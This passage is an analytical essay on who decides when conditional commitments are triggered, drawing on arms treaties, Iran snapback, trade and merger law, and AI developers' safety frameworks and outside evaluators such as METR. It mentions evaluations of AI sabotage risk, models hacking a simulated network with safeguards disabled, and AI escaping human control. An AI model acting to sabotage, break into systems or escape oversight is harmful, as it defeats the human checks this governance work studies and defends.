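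These errors did not affect the trigger, because every attaché put the ships above 35,000 tons, but they did affect the new limit of 45,000 tons, which matched the ships that the attachés imagined. A government only needs to know whether a ship exceeds the old limit to tell if the trigger has been met, but it needs to know by how much to choose a new limit. A clause that lets the parties revise their response as evidence improves is safer than one that fixes the response when the trigger fires. Article 25 was flexible enough for this, since it let each party decide how far to depart, subject to any agreement.

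Britain and the United States also invoked the clause late, giving notice about five months after Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel. The *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, and the *Iowa*, the first American battleship built to the new limit, followed in February 1943. Most of that gap was due to the time needed to design and build the ship, and little of it to the three-month wait. The United States could have started some of the design work on suspicion alone, without breaking any limit.

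### What Iran's breakout time measured

The forecast in the Iran deal is easier to see in the deal's limits than in its trigger. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. In 2015 American officials estimated Iran's at two to three months. They wanted at least a year, so that other governments would have time to detect the attempt and respond. Negotiators worked backwards from that lead time to set limits on equipment and material.

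A rough calculation shows how the limits produce a year. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and a weapon needs about 90 percent. One bomb takes about 28 kilograms of uranium at that level, using the planning figure of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The deal allowed Iran 5,060 basic centrifuges for enriching uranium, each of which does about 0.9 units a year, and a small stockpile enriched to 3.67 percent. Iran could turn that stockpile into about 7 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium with some 360 units of work. The other 21 kilograms would have to come from natural uranium and would take about 4,060 units. The time needed is therefore

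(360 + 4,060) / (5,060 × 0.9) = 0.97 years.

The figure leaves out the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges and build a warhead, so a usable bomb would take longer. It also doesn't account for a possible secret plant, which would shorten the time.

The estimate depends heavily on the stockpile. At a Council meeting in July 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, France said that Iran had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs. Turning about 43 kilograms of it into material for one bomb would take roughly 86 more units of work. The 5,060 centrifuges could do that work in a week because Iran has already done most of the enrichment.

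With the limits in place, inspectors counted centrifuges and weighed uranium instead of re-estimating breakout time. An outsider with access can check these proxies. Because the trigger did not depend on a forecast, a dispute over Iran's compliance could start from measurements. But once Iran exceeded the limits, the year of warning was lost unless somebody acted at once.

### The reversed veto

The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and ended the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Imposing sanctions normally takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. The Western governments expected Russia or China to block new sanctions even if Iran had clearly broken the deal. The resolution therefore provided that, after a complaint of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted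 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

Any state participating in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council would then vote on whether to continue the sanctions relief. If it did not adopt a resolution to do so within 30 days, the old sanctions would return automatically. Britain, France or, while it was a participant, the United States could therefore bring the sanctions back alone by vetoing the resolution, and no permanent member could veto their return. This procedure became known as snapback.

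The standard of proof was low. The notifying state had to believe that Iran's violation was significant, but it did not have to convince a judge, the IAEA or a majority. The Council said only that it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board. The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

Triggering the clause would bring six earlier resolutions back in full, all at once, and Iran had warned that it would then stop keeping its side of the deal. So a participant that found a modest violation had to choose between a diplomatic complaint and ending the agreement.

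### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in May 2018. In August 2020, after the Council rejected an American proposal to extend an arms embargo on Iran, the United States notified the Council of significant non-performance. It argued that it could still do so because paragraph 10 of the resolution names it as one of the "JCPOA participants". Thirteen of the other fourteen members opposed the notification, most of them arguing that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant.

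The Council's president took no action. In September the United States declared that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other government treated them as in force, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The drafters had named the states that could trigger the sanctions' return but had not said whether a state lost that right by leaving the agreement. A clause that gives named parties a right should state what ends that right.

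### The European notification of 2025

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. France, Germany and Britain waited until 28 August 2025 to trigger the mechanism, 51 days before it expired. By then Israel and Iran had fought a twelve-day war, and the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* reports that the Europeans offered to use the 30 days to negotiate an extension. Britain later said that, for an extension, Iran would have to resume cooperation with the IAEA, address concerns about its uranium and return to serious talks.

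On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. It failed without a veto, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed a six-month extension, which failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The Europeans say the sanctions returned on 28 September.

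Russia, China and Iran deny that this happened, partly on procedural grounds. Security Council Report (2025), from a research group that follows the Council, describes a dispute process within the deal, lasting up to 35 days, followed by the 30-day clock. The Iranian Foreign Ministry contended that the Europeans had bypassed the dispute process, which it called an inseparable part of the deal. The Europeans had started that process in January 2020, but the parties never completed it. If the Europeans had restarted it on 28 August, the two stages could have taken 65 days, two weeks longer than they had left.

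The other argument is that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves. The Russian Mission to the UN invoked the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a party that violates an agreement cannot enforce it against others. China traced the crisis to the American withdrawal.

The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans. To start the process, paragraph 11 requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance, and paragraph 10 merely "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures. But the deal is annexed to the resolution and sets out the dispute process first, so the objection is not frivolous. No court has ruled on it, and the drafters gave nobody the power to settle whether a participant had started the process properly.

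### Sanctions without agreement that they exist

The reversed veto worked as its drafters intended, since two permanent members opposed the sanctions but could not stop the procedure. They could still obstruct enforcement, most of which depends on ordinary votes or members' cooperation. In July 2026 Russia and China argued that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council could not even discuss it. They lost that vote eleven to two, with two abstentions, and could not veto the result because the vote was procedural. By September the committee that supervises the sanctions was paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). A week later Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, although eleven members supported it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring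 of Iran*). The United States then sought a new multilateral body to do the monitoring (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

A drafter who reverses a vote has to reverse it for every step the consequence depends on, including the budget, the inspectors and the committee that hears complaints. Otherwise an opponent can still block the consequence at one of those steps, even without the power to block the finding.

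The measurements behind the limits are no longer available either. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. In July, a UN official told the Council that the IAEA had since lost continuity of knowledge across all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities and believed the loss could not be reversed. Nobody outside Iran can now do the breakout calculation with confidence, because it depends most on the amount and location of the enriched uranium.

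### The lamb case

Under world trade law, by contrast, a government makes the forecast and outside judges examine its reasoning. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Safeguards lets a government restrict imports temporarily if a surge in them causes or threatens serious injury to a domestic industry. Threatened injury must be "clearly imminent", and the government must base its finding of a threat on "facts and not merely on allegation, conjecture or remote possibility".

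In 1999 the US International Trade Commission found that imports of lamb, mostly from Australia and New Zealand, threatened American producers with serious injury, but did not find that they had already caused it. The United States imposed three years of restrictions, starting in July 1999, and both exporters challenged them. The Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO dispute panels, ruled in May 2001.

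The Appellate Body divided the test into timing and probability. The injury must be on the very verge of occurring ("imminent"), and there must be a high degree of likelihood that it will occur in the very near future ("clearly"). The Appellate Body attached no number to either part. It also said that recent data matter most when forecasting from a trend, but that an authority should not consider them in isolation from the rest of the period it has investigated, because a few bad months may be only part of a normal cycle.

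The judges reviewed the Commission's reasoning instead of making their own forecast. They asked whether it had examined all the relevant factors, such as import volumes, sales, profits and employment, and whether it had given a reasoned and adequate explanation of how the facts supported its conclusion. An explanation could fail if the Commission had not addressed another plausible reading of the data. This method suits forecasts because a court can check whether someone has ignored contrary evidence, even though it can't verify a probability.

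The Appellate Body rejected the American finding for several reasons. The Commission had counted farmers who raised lambs as part of the industry, though the product in question was lamb meat. It had not adequately explained how the price data supported a finding of threat, and it had not separated the effect of imports from that of other causes. The Appellate Body concluded only that the Commission had not justified its finding, not that there was no threat.

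The exporters won the case, but the United States did not lift the restrictions until November 2001, about 28 months into the planned 36. This kind of review can discourage careless findings, but it is too slow to correct one before its consequences take effect.

The high standard makes sense for trade because a government that waits too long can still impose a safeguard once the injury is visible, and the damage can often be repaired. An AI commitment that used the words "clearly imminent" would set a standard close to "clearly shown" and leave almost no lead time. The method of review is much better suited to AI commitments than the threshold is.

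### A court without judges

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. Panels can still apply the legal test, which has not changed. But a panel's ruling becomes binding only once the WTO's members adopt it, and an appeal suspends adoption. A losing party can therefore keep a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it.

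An appeal can block a ruling for the defending country as easily as one for the challenger. In September 2021 a panel rejected China's complaint about American safeguards on solar cells, and China appealed, so the ruling never took effect. Some WTO members, including China and the European Union, have agreed to use arbitration in place of appeals, but the United States has not.

The WTO has a reversed vote too. Members automatically adopt a panel's ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But appointing judges requires consensus, and one country blocked it. As with the Iran sanctions, the drafters protected the decision from a veto but not a step before or after it. A commitment that relies on a reviewer should therefore state what happens if the reviewer's seats are empty, for example that the last ruling stands.

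### Conditional treaties for AI

Some proposals for AI would have governments sign a treaty now but act only once a named body finds that loss of control is near. Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, outlined a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" in *Time* in November 2024. Countries would agree to halt unsafe training within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control. He would have the public AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States, China and other countries decide how close is too close, because they know how to test models and are independent of AI companies.

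Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Barten developed the idea in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Their treaty would set a level of training compute above which developers need rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine the models and the developers' information security and governance. An international network of the institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. A pause would therefore depend on the network's judgment, with compute determining only which models it examines. This makes compute's weakness as a proxy less harmful than it would be in a direct trigger, though a dangerous model below the level would still escape examination.

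The proposal leaves the network with a problem like the Security Council's. If a pause needs every institute's agreement, a government can protect its own companies by instructing its institute to object, and if one institute is enough, a government can use a pause against a foreign competitor. The vote could be reversed, so that an institute's warning would start a pause after 30 days unless the others voted to let training continue. That would make a pause harder to block, but it would also help a government that wanted to use one against a competitor. The Iran case also suggests that a government on the losing side might deny that the pause was in force.

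Naming the institutes also creates the difficulty that the United States met in 2020. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A treaty that had named the original institutes would have needed rules for successors and for what happens if a government changes its institute's task or closes it.

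Other proposals would start with restrictions and lift them only once it was judged safe to do so, so they need no forecast of danger to take effect. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. It named no body to declare that a consensus existed. The following month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of training from the outset. The coalition's members would still have to judge when it was safe to lift the cap, and any member that expected to win a race would have a reason to say it was safe.

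## Who decides that the trigger has been met

Barten's treaty would let public AI safety institutes decide whether the trigger has been met, but most AI commitments now in force leave that decision to the company that made them. The table compares six possible deciders on five criteria.

| Decider | Access to evidence | Competence | Independence | Speed | Power to make a finding stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
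| Executives | Complete | High | None | Days | Full, inside the company |
| Board or trust | Mostly what executives supply | Varies | Partial | Weeks | Can overrule or replace executives |
| Outside evaluator | What the company agrees to show | High | Good, but needs the company's cooperation | One to three months | Publicity only |
| Expert panel | What the parties submit | High if well chosen | Depends on who appoints it | Weeks to months | Whatever the contract grants |
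| Regulator | Can demand it by law | Often short of specialists | Free of the company, exposed to politics | Months | Orders and fines |
| Court | Can compel documents and testimony | Relies on expert witnesses | High | Months, sometimes years | Binding |

A slow decision leaves less time to put safeguards in place. In the earlier example, the safeguards take 12 months and the median date for the danger is 24 months away. If work starts today, the danger has a 29 percent chance of arriving before the safeguards are ready. Waiting 30 days for a finding that the trigger has been met raises this to 31 percent. Waiting 228 days, as long as the Delaware courts took to resolve the merger case described below, raises it to 43 percent.

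### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force since July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The officer, currently Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation", so the person who applies the AI research threshold can also interpret it.

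Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

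Without such a request, Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each find that the redactions are significant, so no single person can suppress that finding. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it avoids the review that might have corrected the mistake, unless the Trust intervenes.

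The November finding exposed another gap. It concerned Anthropic's overall pace and future models, but the review requirement refers to a model that has crossed the threshold. One could argue that the requirement applies now, because the policy defines a highly capable model by that threshold, or that it will apply only to some later model. The Responsible Scaling Officer would decide.

A report can also leave out evidence without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February Risk Report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

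Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. METR (2026) nearly did so in March, when it reviewed a February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its reviews of the February and August Risk Reports each appeared more than two months after the report. Even a review that arrives on time may come after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

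Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them receive the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the conclusions were right.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

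The committee gained a stronger legal position in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general allowed OpenAI to restructure its for-profit business. Under the terms she announced, the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds would permit it, so it can act when it thinks executives have applied a threshold too leniently. It still depends on staff to tell it what a model can do, and its members have other jobs.

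Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal councils. Its February 2025 framework gives three examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Because these are only examples, an outsider cannot tell in advance which council will decide. When a model reaches an alert threshold, which DeepMind sets below the dangerous level, a council reviews the response plan. A council must also find the safety case adequate before the company makes a model with the dangerous capability generally available. DeepMind revised the framework in September 2025 but kept the decision inside the company.

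### Outside evidence for a company's own finding

OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported test results that it said supported the rating.

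The institute had switched off the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and set them to attack its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted weakness. Both models broke in unaided in every run they completed, whereas an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is good evidence of a large jump in ability, but it doesn't by itself show that the models would succeed against many real systems.

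OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product, so its finding was fairly credible even before the institute reported. Outside evidence matters more when a company rates its model below the threshold and an outside evaluator disagrees. In that case the institute could publish its result, but it has no power to change the rating, and it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily.

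### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the most thorough trial so far of an outside evaluator's access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR calling its access "unprecedented". The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, Bot Mutiny reports. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

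METR worked from records and did not test the unreleased models itself. Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to them. It learned when each model had become available to most staff, a date outsiders normally never see for unreleased models. The records were enough to estimate a trend, but METR had to trust that Anthropic had run its benchmarks properly and supplied the relevant scores.

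Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR. Halfway through the evaluation, before METR had reached a conclusion on how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, Anthropic dropped the planned check of this. If an evaluator's access depends on the company's agreement, as it did here, the company can withdraw evidence after seeing which questions the evaluator is asking.

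METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It had less control in September, when it published a summary of its evaluation of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). It had ten business days of access to the model and its written reasoning, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Neither arrangement gave METR both direct use of the unreleased models and full control of the text.

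In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether the redacted material mattered to METR's findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

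This is a serious reason to withhold details, because a full account of how Anthropic doubled its pace might help others do the same and bring the danger closer. But it also applies to almost everything a reader would need to judge whether the threshold has been met, and Anthropic alone decides how much to withhold. METR wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR's team did not fully agree on the conclusion, and readers could not see the evidence behind the disagreement.

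Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, had set out a stricter standard six weeks earlier. She wrote that outsiders will usually have to trust that an evaluator is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. Published evidence also lets them recognise evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the companies. The November assessment fell well short of that standard, although it did identify its gaps for readers.

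METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from Anthropic. Anthropic did give it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A harder conflict is that a company may refuse further access to an evaluator that criticises it. METR acknowledged that its criticism of redactions carried this risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relationships with companies had influenced the design of an earlier pilot, which allowed companies to withdraw silently.

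Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on companies like Anthropic continuing to work with them. METR's revenue does not, but much of its influence comes from its access to these companies. It still criticised Anthropic. Chan and Huamani quote its finding that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published, but it had already warned investors on 2 November that this might be imminent, so it is unclear how much METR influenced the decision.

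### Embedded evaluators

While METR was still working on that assessment, Anthropic widened its access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that six people from METR have company equipment, workspace and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis, but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

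Embedding an evaluator at Anthropic should help most with speed. An evaluator who already knows the data can comment on a finding within days, and may notice an acceleration before anyone asks about it. But Anthropic can still withhold the evidence from readers.

Daily contact may also weaken the evaluators' independence. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks. Rotating the evaluators every year or two would reduce this risk, though each new team would need time to learn the systems.

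Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture announced a multi-year business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it has more to lose than METR from an unwelcome finding.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require embedded evaluators at other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists them among five elements of possible legislation, alongside testing and auditing. Altman has also supported independent evaluators with this kind of access. A law would remove evaluators' fear of losing access, which no voluntary arrangement can do. Legislators would still have to decide whether an evaluator can declare a trigger met or only advise the company.

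### The panel that was to verify AGI

The choice of who decides can have large commercial consequences. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, licensed only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights to its newest models by deciding that its own work had reached AGI.

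The companies changed this in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Once it did, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep until 2030. In their announcement, the companies did not say who would choose the panel, what evidence its members would see or how they would test for AGI.

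The panel could protect Microsoft against a false declaration by OpenAI, but it could not act if the trigger was met and OpenAI declared nothing. That was reasonable because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration. Under a safety commitment, the company has an incentive not to declare that the trigger has been met, so a panel that must wait for its declaration may never meet. Drafters who use this design should let the panel, or somebody else outside the company, begin the inquiry.

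The companies made the panel largely irrelevant before it had verified anything. Under an amendment announced in April 2026, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a cap, whatever progress its technology makes. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Two well-advised companies with billions of dollars at stake replaced a judgment about AGI with fixed dates. A safety commitment that did the same would no longer be tied to the danger it was meant to address.

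### A court that judges expectations

Merger contracts have long relied on judgments about the future. Months usually pass between signing and completion, and the buyer can withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect", a serious and lasting decline in its business. Many contracts also let the buyer withdraw if a breach "would reasonably be expected" to cause such an effect. The harm need not have happened yet, so a judge has to assess a forecast. Delaware's Court of Chancery hears many of these cases because many American companies are incorporated there.

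In a 2005 case, *Frontier Oil v. Holly*, the court considered whether a threatened lawsuit over pollution met this condition. It said that "would" implies a greater likelihood than "could" or "might", but that the difference is hard to quantify. The party claiming the effect had to offer evidence from which a judge could estimate the probability that the lawsuit would succeed, and it did not.

*Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) was the first case in which a Delaware court let a buyer withdraw because of a material adverse effect. Fresenius, a German health-care group, had agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's business collapsed soon afterwards, with revenue in each of the next four quarters more than 25 percent lower than a year earlier. Anonymous letters then alleged that Akorn had violated drug regulations, and Fresenius's investigators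 found serious problems with the reliability of its data. Fresenius terminated the agreement in April 2018, and Akorn sued to force it to complete the purchase.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster had to decide two questions. The first was whether Akorn had already suffered a material adverse effect, which he could answer largely from its accounts. He found that the decline had lasted a year, showed no sign of ending and came mainly from problems specific to Akorn. The second was whether the regulatory violations would reasonably be expected to cause a material adverse effect. To answer that, he had to forecast what the regulator would demand, how long the repairs would take and how much the company would lose while it delayed new products.

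Laster applied an objective test, so Fresenius's sincere fears did not matter. Fresenius had to show more than a mere risk of serious harm, but did not have to show that the harm was certain. Laster estimated the cost at about $900 million, or 21 percent of the price Fresenius had agreed to pay, and concluded that a reasonable buyer would consider this material over the long term. He declined to treat any percentage as a general threshold.

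The court could answer these questions because it could compel evidence. The parties submitted nearly 1,900 exhibits and 54 depositions, and 16 witnesses, seven of them experts, testified at trial. The court also moved fast. Laster ruled 161 days after Akorn sued, and Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in December, 228 days after the suit began. Akorn filed for bankruptcy in 2020, which is consistent with the forecast, though losing the merger had also hurt the company.

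A year later, in *Channel Medsystems v. Boston Scientific*, the same court rejected a forecast of harm. A senior employee at Channel, which was developing a medical device, had falsified documents, and Boston Scientific withdrew from a purchase worth up to $275 million. But the American drug regulator had accepted Channel's plan to correct the problem, and later approved the device on schedule. The court ordered Boston Scientific to complete the purchase. In both cases the court based its decision on what the alarming facts were likely to cause, and it reached opposite conclusions.

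Delaware's method would suit an AI commitment better than its standard of proof would. Laster made the forecast himself after hearing from experts, whereas the trade judges in the lamb case reviewed another body's reasoning. A judge could do as Laster did with METR's redacted evidence, in private if necessary, but only if the commitment gave somebody the right to sue. Delaware puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to leave a merger, because withdrawal defeats the other side's main expectation, and by 2018 courts had refused such requests for years. A rule that strict would too often fail to recognise that a trigger had been met, if all the trigger required was better security.

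### Splitting the work

Laster relied on experts for the forecasts and applied the contract himself. The EU's AI Act divides the work in a similar way. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the European Commission if the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand information, evaluate the model and decide what to do. Developers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the Act's compute threshold, so the duty can begin with a forecast.

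Splitting the work lets a drafter assign each task to a body that can do it. An evaluator who understands AI research doesn't need to know what effects a pause would have, and a trustee who applies the rule doesn't need to estimate the pace of progress. Splitting the work also makes it easier to see what people disagree about. If METR had supplied a probability that Anthropic's pace had doubled and the Trust had applied a published probability threshold, critics could have challenged either the probability or the threshold. Instead, Anthropic made a single finding that combined its own unpublished forecast and reading of the rule.

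Dividing the work between an evaluator and a trustee is less useful if the rule is vague. Cotra thinks companies' present claims about safety are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. If a trustee has to decide whether a doubling is "substantially" due to AI, the trustee is forecasting again. The evaluator may also know the trigger level and bias the estimate. Publishing a full range of probabilities makes this harder but not impossible. The evaluator also still depends on the company for evidence.

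A drafter can also let two bodies each make a finding, and choose whether the trigger requires one finding or both. Suppose the company and an outside evaluator each detect a real crossing of the threshold 70 percent of the time, each raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is no crossing, and make their errors independently.

| Rule | Real crossings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
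| Both must find that the trigger has been met | 49% | 1% |
| Either finding is enough | 91% | 19% |

The second rule suits a consequence that would do little harm if triggered by a false alarm, such as preparing safeguards, and the first suits one for which a false alarm would do almost as much harm as a miss. In practice, the evaluator sees much of the same evidence as the company, so their errors will overlap more than in the table and a second opinion will change the results less.

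For Anthropic's AI research threshold, a clause that splits the work might read:

> On 1 March and 1 September, an evaluator publishes the probability that Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled or will double within 12 months, counting only progress caused by AI. The evaluator must be approved by the Trust and have access to all relevant evidence. If the probability exceeds 20 percent, the Trust must declare the condition met within 14 days or publish its reasons for finding otherwise.

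Anthropic's executives would supply evidence and could argue against a finding, but they would not make the finding themselves. The Trust could still disagree with the evaluator, which is useful if the evaluator has made an obvious mistake, though it would have to do so publicly and within two weeks. Readers could see from the published probability how far the Trust had departed from the rule.

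## How the bound party can game the trigger, and how to prevent it

Even if an outsider makes the finding, the bound party controls much of the evidence. It can game the trigger by choosing a friendly forecaster, testing late or weakly, reporting a flattering figure, or changing what the clause covers. The best evidence on gaming comes from government budgets. Many governments must keep their deficits under a limit, and they write the growth forecasts used to judge whether they will. A few years later, anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome.

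### Choosing a friendly forecaster

The forecasts most favorable to the bound party are usually its own. A finance ministry that predicts strong growth also predicts high tax revenue, so it can promise a small deficit without raising taxes or cutting spending. In 2001 the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped persuade Congress to cut taxes and spend more. The ten-year outlook soon became a deficit of about $5 trillion.

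*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compares official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) focuses on 17 European countries with at least ten years of forecasts. The table shows how over-optimistic the average forecast was.

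| Years ahead | Budget balance, 33 countries (% of GDP) | Growth, 33 countries (percentage points) | Budget balance, 17 European countries (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

American and British budget forecasts for three years ahead were too optimistic by about 3 percent of GDP. This roughly equalled the two countries' average deficits, so both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear. Frankel suggests that the bias grows with the horizon because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. A drafter who asks for a longer forecast to gain lead time therefore also gives a biased forecaster more freedom.

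Budget rules did not remove the bias. The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact limits the deficits of countries that use the euro to 3 percent of GDP. Frankel found that for every 1 percent by which output exceeded its trend, the error in two-year budget forecasts rose by about 0.5 percent of GDP in countries under the Pact, compared with about 0.26 percent across all countries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, according to Frankel and Schreger, euro countries forecast a deficit above 3 percent two years ahead only once. Actual deficits exceeded the limit more often in euro countries than elsewhere. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* notes that some governments kept predicting deficits below 3 percent even after the euro crisis began in 2010.

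### Gaming or honest error

Officials can publish optimistic forecasts for innocent reasons. Frankel notes that a ministry may publish an ambitious plan as its forecast, knowing that spending will exceed it, because an ambitious goal still leads to a better result. Officials may also find it hard to tell a temporary change from a lasting one. They were too optimistic in both booms and slumps, expecting booms to last and slumps to end.

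Frankel and Schreger therefore compared euro countries whose deficits had exceeded 3 percent with other European countries above the same limit, controlling for the year and the state of the economy. The euro countries, which faced possible sanctions or at least embarrassment, made forecasts that were more optimistic by 1.7 percent of GDP one year ahead and by more than 2 percent two years ahead. Euro countries within the limit were not significantly more optimistic than the rest. This suggests that the extra optimism was not simply honest error, which would not normally depend on whether a country had broken a rule.

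The evidence is weaker on whether the 3 percent line itself mattered. When Frankel and Schreger also allowed for optimism in euro countries rising with the size of the deficit, crossing the line no longer had a statistically significant effect of its own. The rule probably distorted the forecasts, but officials may have sincerely believed them.

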